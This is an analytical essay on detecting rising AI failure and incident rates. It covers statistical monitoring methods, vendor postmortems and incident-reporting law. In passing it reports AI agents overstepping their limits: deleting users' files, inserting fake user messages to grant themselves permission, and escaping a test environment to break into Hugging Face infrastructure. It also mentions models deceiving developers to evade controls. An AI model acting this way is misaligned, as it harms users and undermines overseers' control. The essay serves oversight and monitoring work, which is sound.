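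The 60-day rule is likely to combine more unrelated incidents by mistake as incidents become more frequent. If Claude deletes files for one user a month, few separate cases fall close together. If it does so every day, many do, and the rule may combine them. The check found six unrelated deletions in a single group, but nobody checked groups of two. Such errors would make the rise look smaller than it was.

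The check also made the opposite kind of error. It counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five separate incidents, although the paper's descriptions suggest that two were later reports of events already on the list. One of those events, the deletion of a company's database, had been in the news in July 2025, before the study period began. The count is therefore based on when posts appeared, which is not always when the incidents happened.

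### From 65 incidents to 319

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, while related posts rose 1.7-fold. The researchers compared the two periods with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every early day with every late day and counts how often the late day had more incidents. The late day had more in about 99% of the 1,024 pairs, and the p-value was about five in a trillion. The p-value assumes that days are independent, which they are not when a story spreads, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

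The researchers also fitted a steady growth rate of 47% a month to all 152 days. Adjusting for the number of related posts and of negative posts about AI reduced this to about 27% a month. The growth was still significant when they also allowed for overdispersion, but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.006).

Comparing the first month with the last can't show when the rate changed, or whether it changed suddenly. The 88 days in between had 314 incidents, or 3.6 a day, compared with 2.0 a day in the first month and 10.0 in the last. Steady growth between those two rates would have produced about 415 incidents, so the rise was probably concentrated towards the end. Finding out when it happened would take a change-point scan of the daily counts. Linking a date to a particular AI model would be harder still, since the paper lists about ten major releases in those five months.

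The comparison also can't show whether AI systems became more likely to misbehave, because the use of agents grew quickly during this period and nobody outside AI companies knows how many sessions the agents ran. *Scheming in the wild* notes that estimating propensity would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Companies that sell coding agents have that number, or at least the number of sessions.

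### Was July 2026 a record?

The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory still relies on posts on X. The observatory's July cases included agents that inserted fake messages from the user to give themselves permission to act.

*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the monthly figures from the observatory's report of 28 August. It lists 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. News outlets called the July count a record, although the prototype had found 319 in its last period.

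The length of the window explains the apparent contradiction. The earlier period, in February and March, averaged 10.0 incidents a day over 32 days, about the same as July's 9.9. The record was set in the 30 days up to 7 August, which had 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March.

The July peak is only 7% higher than the March peak. If both cover about 30 days and the underlying rate didn't change, a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. The "near-doubling" from June to July is much too large to be chance, but June was unusually quiet, at half the March peak, so the rise mostly returned the count to its spring level.

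| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

A change of method could still affect the comparison. The March peak is close to the prototype's figure for nearly the same weeks, which suggests that any recount of the early data changed little. But if the observatory changed its scoring model or added search terms after March, July would be hard to compare with earlier months. The observatory now calls its cases "loss of control" incidents, where the paper called them "scheming-related", and the definition may have broadened when the name changed.

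It would also help to know how many related posts appeared in June and July. If those doubled too, the simplest explanation would be that people were posting more. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases and that the observatory thinks it misses many others. The observatory may miss a larger share as developers get used to agents ignoring instructions and post about it less.

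What an analyst counts also matters. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of July's 300 or more cases in a single entry in its monitor of AI incidents in the news. An analyst who counted the monitor's entries would record one incident and miss the surge that the observatory found.

### Forecasts of incident counts

Abraham and colleagues also published forecasts, including one of 0.8 self-driving car incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. The lower end is impossible because the number of incidents can't be negative. A range of zero to two would have covered nearly every month of the previous decade, so a correct forecast would be only weak evidence that the method can predict incidents.

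For deepfakes they used three standard forecasting models, each predicting the 12 months after September 2025.

| Model | Incidents per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, which expects a return towards the long-run average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA, which expects the count to level off | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet, which extends the recent trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The average of the three models is 9.3, which the paper offers as a central estimate for planning, but it lies outside the ranges of two of them. Their disagreement is more informative than the average because it shows that past counts aren't enough to tell whether deepfake incidents are levelling off, falling or still growing.

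The AI Incident Database's later additions allow a rough check. Atherton counted 148 new entries of all kinds from May to July 2026. Deepfakes made up about a quarter of the database in October 2025, and the same share of the new entries would be about 12 a month. But the new entries include older events. If a third of the deepfake entries described events from those three months, counting by event date would give about four a month so far, with late reports still to come. Between them, these two figures are consistent with all three forecasts. Judging the forecasts properly would require counting the whole year's deepfake incidents by event date, after allowing time for late reports.

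If incidents had kept growing at CLTR's rate of 47% a month, the observatory would have recorded about 1,900 in July 2026, six times the actual number. Instead, the daily rate fell by half between March and June. CLTR itself did not publish a forecast.

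## Monitoring the failure rate inside a deployed AI service

Unlike outside observers of AI incidents, a developer knows how many answers its model gave and can check a sample of them. Even so, developers have sometimes taken weeks to establish that their own service had got worse.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different version. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's account, reports that the error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. By then engineers had introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes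 removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

The first complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, more than three weeks after the first bug, because complaints kept becoming more frequent. It corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout two weeks later.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests had missed the problem, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Misrouted requests were also rare in mid-August, when a test of 1,000 questions sent through the live system would have included only about eight. Engineers couldn't easily look for bad answers because privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

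Anthropic responded by writing more sensitive tests, running them continuously on the live service, adding a check for unexpected characters, and building better tools for tracing user feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests and was relying more on evaluations instead. He has a point about known bugs, which an exact test catches more easily than any statistical method, but monitoring is meant to catch bugs that nobody has anticipated.

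### Later cases

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case that autumn. Complaints about Codex, its coding agent, increased after a model launch in September, while the main product metrics showed nothing unusual. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that after a week of full-time work, investigators found several small faults but no single large one. The small faults included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The language bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

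Anthropic had trouble again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its coding product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to cut waiting times | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
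| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The company again says that it couldn't at first tell the reports from normal variation, and that its tests did not reproduce the problems. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. A 3% drop appeared only in one of a broader set of tests run during the investigation. A drop that small is easy to miss, because if a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

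Outages get a much faster response. In June 2026 about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the first public notice in Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) went up at 17:29. In September the first notice came seven minutes after the failures began, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A failed request produces an error code that a computer can count, but the server records a bad answer as a success, so a person or a program has to grade the answers to count the bad ones.

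### How many graded answers a small fault takes

Suppose a service grades a random sample of its answers automatically. The grader flags 1% of normal answers and 11% of answers affected by a fault. The overall flag rate is then

1% + 10% × (share of answers affected)

which gives 1.08% when the fault affects 0.8% of answers and 2.6% when it affects 16%.

A team can run a CUSUM score on these flags, adding one log-likelihood ratio for each graded answer. A threshold of ln(10,000,000), or about 16.1, guarantees the team's target average of at least ten million graded answers between false alarms.

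| | Small fault | Large fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1.08% | 2.6% |
| Added to the score by a flagged answer | 0.077 | 0.956 |
| Added by an unflagged answer | −0.0008 | −0.0163 |
| Average gain per answer during the fault | 0.0000315 | 0.0090 |
| Graded answers needed | about 510,000 | about 1,800 |

At 20,000 graded answers a day, the large fault takes about two hours to detect and the small one takes 25 days. Anthropic's routing error stayed small for 24 days. A team with this system would probably still have been waiting for its first alarm when the traffic change made the fault 20 times as common.

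The guarantee is very cautious for small faults. By my calculation, a threshold of about 5.7 would give ten million answers between false alarms for the first score and cut the delay to about 150,000 answers, or a week and a half at most. For the large fault, the equivalent threshold is 10.8 and the delay is about 1,100 answers.

But a score tuned to such a small rise is sensitive to small errors in the estimated normal flag rate. With 100,000 past answers, the team can estimate that rate only to within about 0.06 percentage points. If the true rate is 1.06% and the team believes it is 1%, the first score drifts upwards even without a fault and crosses 16.1 after about a million answers. The second score falls on average when the flag rate is 1.08%, so it would catch the small fault only by luck. The team therefore needs both scores and another way to find small faults.

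### Splitting by server, version or task

A fault that affects 0.8% of all answers may affect a large share of the answers from one group of servers. Suppose the service has 50 equal groups and the whole fault sits in one of them. That group handles 2% of traffic, so 40% of its answers are faulty, and its flag rate is 5%. A CUSUM tuned to that rate raises an alarm after about 390 graded answers from the group. Since the group supplies one in 50 graded answers, that takes about 19,500 graded answers overall, or just under a day instead of 25 days.

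This split doesn't increase the number of false alarms. Each group's score gives a false alarm once in ten million of that group's graded answers, which is once in 500 million across the service. Fifty such scores together give one false alarm per ten million answers, the same as a single score for the whole service. False alarms become more frequent when the same answers are split in several ways. Scores by server, version and task, plus one for the total, would give up to four times as many, or one every 125 days.

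The score for the total is still necessary, because a fault spread evenly across all 50 groups would take 50 times as long to show up in any one of them.

Anthropic's faults were unevenly spread. At its peak, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but only 0.18% of those made through Amazon's cloud service and fewer than 0.0004% of those made through Google's. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Stickiness makes a fault easier to find when failures are grouped by user, but several flags from one conversation are not independent evidence, so a team should grade only one answer per conversation or allow for the clustering.

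The three changes of spring 2026 each affected a different slice of traffic at a different time, which Anthropic says made the combined effect look like broad, inconsistent decline. OpenAI's Codex team split its data by training models to predict how many users stayed from hour to hour, using features such as software version, operating system, server cluster and hardware. The analysis gave some support to tests that had found the older hardware slightly worse, and the team removed that hardware.

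### Signals and how they drift

The example log has twelve incidents in 120 days. A service that grades 20,000 answers a day and flags 1% of them gets 200 flags a day, so minor failures reveal a change far sooner than serious incidents do. If the flag rate tripled along with the incident rate, the score would reach 16.1 in about an hour and a half. Detecting a tripling from incidents alone, with a threshold of 4, takes 47 days. But the two rates may not move together. A fault that makes answers slightly clumsier could double the flags without causing any incidents, and a dangerous fault could leave the flag rate unchanged.

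Four signals are common, and each can drift while the service stays the same, or stay the same while it gets worse.

| Signal | When the grader or form changes | When users change | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | A more visible button brings more reports | News of a decline makes people look for faults | Users overlook mistakes that read well |
| Automatic flags | A new version moves the rate overnight | The grader misreads new topics or languages | A new writing style sets off false flags |
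| Human grading of a sample | New staff are stricter or more lenient | Requests get harder | Graders miss more in longer answers |
| Agent actions that users undo | The team counts partial undoing differently | Experienced users stop checking | Larger edits give users more to undo |

User reports don't require a grader, and they have revealed faults that the developer's own tests missed. In *Model output quality* (2025), its status notice for the 2025 faults, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. But user reports can also mislead. The Decoder covered an earlier wave of complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model. A team that treated those complaints as a rise in the failure rate would have searched for a fault that probably didn't exist.

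A user's report of a failure is most useful when the team can trace it to its source. OpenAI's improved feedback command for Codex recorded which hardware had produced each conversation, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. The team had also advertised the command to get more reports, so counts from before and after the change weren't comparable.

An agent's actions can reveal a decline before anyone grades the results. LeadDev reports that a user named Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that the agent had shifted from reading files before acting to editing first. A developer could track the share of edits that an agent makes without first reading the file, and wouldn't need to look at anyone's conversation to do it. The developer would still need to check this signal against results, because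 a better model may need to read less.

Human grading is the most trustworthy signal but also the scarcest. At 200 answers a day, and with the same grading accuracy as before, the large fault would take nine days to detect and the small one seven years. Human graders are more useful for checking the automatic grader. To check it, a team can keep a fixed set of old answers and have the automatic grader mark them again every day. The answers don't change, so if the number of flags rises beyond the grader's usual variation, the grader has changed. In the example, a rise in false flags from 1% to 1.1% looks the same as a fault affecting 1% of answers.

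Narrow signals can be far more sensitive than general ones. Suppose a check for foreign characters flags one normal answer in 100,000 and 5% of answers with a particular bug. If the bug affects 0.8% of answers, the CUSUM needs about 14,000 answers to detect it with this check, compared with 510,000 with the general grader. The check also takes little enough compute to run on every answer. Like Hearn's unit test, however, it finds only the kind of failure that somebody expected.

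### Tracking risk with confidence sequences

A CUSUM needs to know the flag rate before and after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that doesn't. The team chooses a measure of error with a fixed minimum and maximum, and a tolerance. The test then has three steps:

1. From a graded sample taken before deployment, calculate an upper limit for the normal error rate.
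2. After each new graded answer, calculate a lower limit for the error rate in use, taken from a confidence sequence so that it remains valid however often the team looks.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of *ever* raising an alarm is at most a chosen figure, such as 5%. The tolerance is meant to separate harmful changes from benign ones. For example, a medical model may see far more flu cases each winter but diagnose them just as well. A test for any change in the data would still raise an alarm every year.

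The test works even if the error rate drifts gradually, because it then tracks the average rate since deployment. This makes it slow to detect a jump in a service that has run well for a long time. Suppose the example service has graded a million normal answers, the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, and the flag rate jumps to 2.6%. The average needs another 450,000 answers, or 23 days, just to pass 1.5%, while the CUSUM detects the jump in two hours.

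Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does, which removes the dilution. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly compares the range of plausible error rates since the start with ranges calculated backwards from the present. It raises an alarm when the ranges no longer overlap, and the delay is shorter when the harm is larger.

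### When nobody knows which answers were wrong

These methods need graded answers, but for many predictions the correct answer isn't known until too late. A bank learns only years later whether a borrower repaid. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. It then uses past cases with known outcomes to set a cutoff, and monitors the share of new inputs whose predicted error is above it.

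The second model can be inaccurate, because it only has to rank cases roughly from easy to hard. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They withheld most of the training data for one subgroup, so that the first model would do badly on it, and then gradually reintroduced the subgroup. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the cutoff still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually fewer than a quarter of the cases above the cutoff were false alarms, though in some tests up to 40% were.

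The false alarm guarantee assumes that easy cases which look hard do not become more common, and nobody can check this without outcomes. For example, if long questions used to be difficult for the model, and many customers start asking long questions that it handles well, the alarm may sound even though the failure rate has not risen.

A bigger gap for AI services is that the second model predicts error from the input alone. It can detect a change in what people ask, but it would miss a broken server. If users had sent the same questions in August 2025 as in July, the predicted error would have been the same, even though the servers were producing worse answers. A grader that also checks the answer would be better, although it makes errors too.

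### Weighted conformal martingales

*WATCH* (2025) instead measures how strange each new case looks compared with past ones. If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so *p*, the share of past cases at least as strange as the new one, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler whose money is multiplied by 1.5 − *p* after each case is then playing a fair game. A run of strange cases, with *p* near 0.1, multiplies the money by about 1.4 each time. As with other betting methods, the team raises the alarm when the gambler's money grows large enough.

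The ordinary version of this bet, called a conformal martingale, raises an alarm for any change, and Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise it for that. *WATCH* adds weights so that the bet ignores mild changes in the mix of inputs. For example, if coding questions rise from 20% to 40% of traffic, counting each past coding question twice and every other past question 0.75 times makes the past sample match the current mix. The money then grows only if answers to similar questions have become stranger, or if users are asking questions unlike any in the past sample. The method also helps tell these two cases apart. The first suggests a fault, and the second suggests a gap in the model's training.

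The weights have to be learned from the same incoming data, so a team should expect them to be unreliable just after a sudden change. The strangeness score also has to measure something that changes when the model fails. If it measures answer length, a model that starts giving short, wrong answers may never look strange.

### When the model changes the outcomes it is judged by

Suppose a hospital model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 15 patients have the complication instead of 30, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. If doctors later trust the model less and treat fewer people, its apparent accuracy improves even though the model hasn't changed.

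Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because they are mostly the ones the model rated low-risk. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, few untreated outcomes remain for checking whether its warnings are still right.

When an AI service blocks answers that look dangerous, the failure rate among the answers users see depends on both the model and the filter, so a better filter can hide a worse model. The developer can grade the blocked answers without exposing anyone to them, and should track the failure rate both before and after filtering. If only the rate before filtering is rising, users aren't seeing failures more often, but they depend more on the filter.

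### Burn-rate alerts

Engineers who keep websites running usually work with an error budget instead of a baseline. If they promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of requests. The *burn rate* is the actual failure rate divided by the permitted rate. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

Google's engineers popularised a set of alerts based on the burn rate. One wakes an engineer when the burn rate over the past hour exceeds 14.4, a rate that uses up 2% of the month's error budget in an hour. This alert also checks the past five minutes, so that it stops soon after the problem ends. Slower alerts use thresholds of 6 over six hours and 1 over three days.

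Under that promise, the June 2026 outage had a burn rate of about 100. If there were no errors beforehand, the hourly average would have passed the limit in under nine minutes, so the standard alert works well for an outage.

Burn-rate alerting is poorly suited to detecting a decline in quality. Suppose the example service allows 1.5% of its graded answers to be flagged. Even if a fault affected every answer, the flag rate would be 11% and the burn rate only 7.3, too low to trigger the most urgent alert. The large fault has a burn rate of 1.7, and the three-day alert would catch it after about 22 hours, compared with two hours for the CUSUM. The small fault has a burn rate of 0.7, so it would never exceed the budget.

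I would still keep a slow burn-rate alert alongside a CUSUM. The alert's limit is based on the service's promised reliability, so it doesn't change when staff re-estimate the normal failure rate.

### From raw event to alarm

Much of the delay in the 2025 and 2026 cases came from missing links between complaints, servers and changes. A pipeline that avoids this could work as follows:

1. Record each answer's time, model version, system instructions, server group, product and type of task. Keep these labels even where privacy rules prevent staff from reading the conversation.
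2. Choose answers for grading at random, with known probabilities. A team may grade more answers from a new release or a risky task, as long as it weights them back when it calculates the total.
3. Grade them with a fixed version of the grader, and run the grader on the reference set every day.
4. Keep one answer per conversation, merge repeated reports of the same failure, and allow for grades and reports that arrive late.
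5. Update a score for the total and one for each server group, version and task, with thresholds chosen for the combined number of false alarms.
6. When a score crosses its threshold, check the reference set, the mix of tasks and the logging first. These checks take minutes and will explain some of the alarms.
7. List every change to the service since the score last stood at zero, and begin with those that affected the slice where it rose.

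The final step uses CUSUM's best estimate of when the fault began, which is the last time the score was zero. In the 2025 case, a score tuned to a large fault would probably have given 29 August, and the change log would have listed a traffic change on that day.

The list should include experiments that seem irrelevant. In spring 2026, two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it hard to reproduce the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and one of them hid the bug in most of the sessions that staff tested. OpenAI's Codex team removed more than 60 optional settings during its investigation, partly to reduce the number of possible causes.

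### Resetting the baseline after a release

A new version may have a different normal flag rate for harmless reasons, such as a chattier style that the grader flags more often. If the team keeps the old baseline, it gets false alarms. If it measures a new baseline after every release, it can miss a real decline that is spread over many releases. Suppose each monthly release raises the flag rate by a twentieth of its current value, so the first raises it from 1% to 1.05%. After twelve releases the rate is 1.8%, but no score has indicated a problem.

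On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning its model did. Its own tests had shown that this made answers slightly worse, but the company judged the time saved to be worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. Resetting the baseline the week of the change could have seemed natural to a monitoring team, but the team would then have recorded the lower quality as normal.

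The safest way to reset the baseline is to run the old and new versions side by side on randomly chosen users, so that outside influences such as news coverage affect both. The team decides in advance how large a rise in the failure rate it will accept, say 0.2 percentage points, and adopts the new baseline only if the upper end of the 95% range for the rise is below that. If the new version is really no worse, it has a 90% chance of passing with about 52,000 graded answers from each version, which takes just over five days at 10,000 a day from each. The new version can serve only a few per cent of users during the test, because the team can grade a larger share of its answers.

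If the release fails, the old baseline stays and the score keeps running. Someone may still accept the higher failure rate, for example because the new version does more useful work, but then the records show who made that decision.

Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which are periods of limited use before full release, for any change that might make its models less capable. These help only if someone measures the right thing during them. Early users of a new version tend to try harder tasks than usual, so the side-by-side comparison is worth repeating after a few weeks. That comparison can't reveal a fault that affects both versions, such as a broken server they share, which is another reason to keep computing the score for the total throughout.

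Steps as small as a twentieth will still go undetected, because a team would need about 700,000 graded answers from each version to have a 90% chance of detecting one. The accumulated rise is much easier to detect. Comparing the twelfth release with the version from a year earlier takes only about 3,700 answers from each. A developer could keep one old version available and compare it with the current one every few months, or send a stored set of requests to both. Stored requests go out of date as people find new uses for a model, so the developer would need to add new ones and send each addition to both versions.

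Changing the grader also requires running the old and new graders side by side, then adjusting the baseline by the difference between their results. The team should not replace the grader and the model in the same week, because it then couldn't tell which change moved the failure rate.

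## Escalation rules that respond to a rate instead of a single incident

Detecting a rising failure rate is useful only if someone has to act on it. Most rules for AI incidents require escalation when a single incident reaches a set level of harm, so no one has to respond to a run of minor incidents.

Gomez and colleagues examined what such rules miss by walking ten AI incidents through an escalation framework of their own. The framework is a flowchart for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and it has eight criteria:

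1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some exclude military uses?
3. Is it one of the few events, such as help with a biological weapon, that escalate at once?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a scale of 1 to 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
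7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if its severity is at least 4 and it crosses borders. Some lesser cases lead to an alert, and the rest are discarded. Of the ten incidents, five escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

### The Grok images

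One of the five was the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, users made about 6,700 an hour. At one minute per image, it would have taken 112 reviewers working at once to keep up.

Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, which is too low to escalate. Under the fourth criterion, they treated the images as one cluster with a shared cause and assessed the combined harm, which led to escalation. The same step changed the outcome for psychological harm from chatbots.

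The paper is inconsistent about the severity of the combined harm. It puts the Grok cluster at level 4 to 5, but also reports that neither this case nor the psychological one reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining categories, so both escalations seem to rest partly on the assessors' judgement.

Grouping by cause also measures how much harm has accumulated, not how fast it is occurring. None of the eight criteria uses the figure of 6,700 an hour.

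Ten walkthroughs can't establish a detection rate, and the same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. Even five correct escalations out of five independent cases would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%, and these five weren't independent, since one database entry about a Russian propaganda network belongs to two of them. The team also didn't test a large set of ordinary incidents, so nobody knows how often the framework would escalate trivial ones. The exercise does provide a clear example of how assessing incidents one at a time can miss a large harm.

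### The EU AI Act

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act assesses incidents individually, and the legal text largely bears this out. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
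- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73*, the reporting rule as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten if someone died, and two if the incident involves infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several countries. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns of a serious incident, so minor incidents don't trigger one, however many there are.

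The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" in the first aim of reporting. But it confirms that companies don't have to report ordinary incidents, and it lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples. If the example log came from a high-risk system, its failure rate could triple without the authorities finding out.

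Gomez and colleagues don't discuss one partial exception. The draft limits reports about fundamental rights to significant breaches "on a large scale", and one of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different backgrounds. That example depends on how often the system fails, but the draft gives no number, baseline or period.

A trend test would fit naturally in Article 72 of the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, companies must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. They don't have to test whether failures are becoming more frequent, or report it if they are. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could use the template to ask each company for a baseline, a test and an observation period.

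It is less clear when these duties begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so there is probably little to report until December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed rules. The final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation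 Timeline* reviewed progress in summer 2026.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that future incidents may not be reportable. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for information on related patterns, including near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident. Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report, as the Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

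### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Gomez and colleagues criticise the law for setting very high thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They are right that the law has no provision for adding up smaller incidents. But those thresholds apply to only one of the four kinds of critical incident. A single injury is enough if it results from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

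From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report will be useful for accountability but too slow to detect a sudden rise. If two incidents a year were normal, the annual total would have to reach about six before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the report might arrive months after the rise began. If the report included the month of each incident, outsiders could at least run a trend test.

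### Two laws that already count minor incidents

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest to the methods in the earlier sections. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has created, or may create, an unacceptable risk to health. The manufacturer compares the incidents with the foreseeable frequency or severity it stated in advance, and its monitoring plan must specify the statistical method and the observation period.

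The law doesn't prescribe either of these, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the example log came from a medical device and the manufacturer used a one-sided 5% test. With an observation period of 30 days, it would compare the last six incidents with an expected two. The chance of six or more is 1.7%, so the increase is significant. With a period of 120 days, it would compare twelve incidents with an expected eight. The chance of twelve or more is 11%, so the increase isn't significant. A short period can also lead to false reports. If the manufacturer ran the 30-day test every month and reported any month with six or more incidents, a device whose failure rate never changed would have an 18% chance of a false report each year.

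The other law is DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures and cyberattacks at financial firms. Its detailed rules count recurring minor incidents as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

1. They have happened at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Together, they meet the criteria for a major incident.

All but the smallest firms have to check for such groups every month. The thresholds for a major incident include more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10% of the clients who use the service. An incident that affects critical services usually has to pass two such thresholds to count as major.

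Suppose the twelve incidents in the example log have the same cause, each affects 12,000 different clients of a bank, and the bank has already passed a second threshold. The total number of affected clients then passes 100,000 at the ninth incident. The table shows the result under each law for the three orderings of the same intervals, with a 30-day period for the medical test.

| Order of the intervals | Medical device test, run every 30 days | DORA total passes 100,000 |
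|---|---|---|
| As logged | Significant in the fourth month | Day 103 |
| Long and short alternating | Never significant | Day 90 |
| Reversed | Significant in the first month | Day 73 |

All three logs trigger the DORA rule, and the one in which incidents are slowing down triggers it first. A system that failed exactly once every 15 days would also trigger it, with its ninth incident coming on day 135. This is reasonable, since 100,000 affected clients matter whether or not the failure rate has changed. But a regulator who wants to detect acceleration also needs a rule like Article 88.

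Both laws already cover some AI. If an AI system is itself a medical device, the AI Act requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers other incidents. The Commission's draft guidance applies the same split to credit-scoring and insurance systems at firms covered by DORA. A hospital's scan-reading software is therefore subject to a trend test that usually wouldn't apply to a general chatbot giving medical advice.

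There is little public evidence of how well either rule works. EU financial supervisors must publish yearly totals of major incidents under DORA, but they don't have to list recurring ones separately. The closest evidence comes from England's hospital regulator. One hospital trust, Mid Staffordshire, kept explaining away the alerts about it, which shows that a rule also has to specify how good an explanation must be.

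### Tolerances for continuing harms

Some harms have no separate incidents to count. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild harm that affects a large population all the time, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A rule that escalates whenever such harm exists would always be triggered, and waiting for a distinct incident would mean never escalating. Gomez and colleagues instead propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which a developer or regulator measures the harm continuously and responds when it passes a level set in advance.

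Banks already compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

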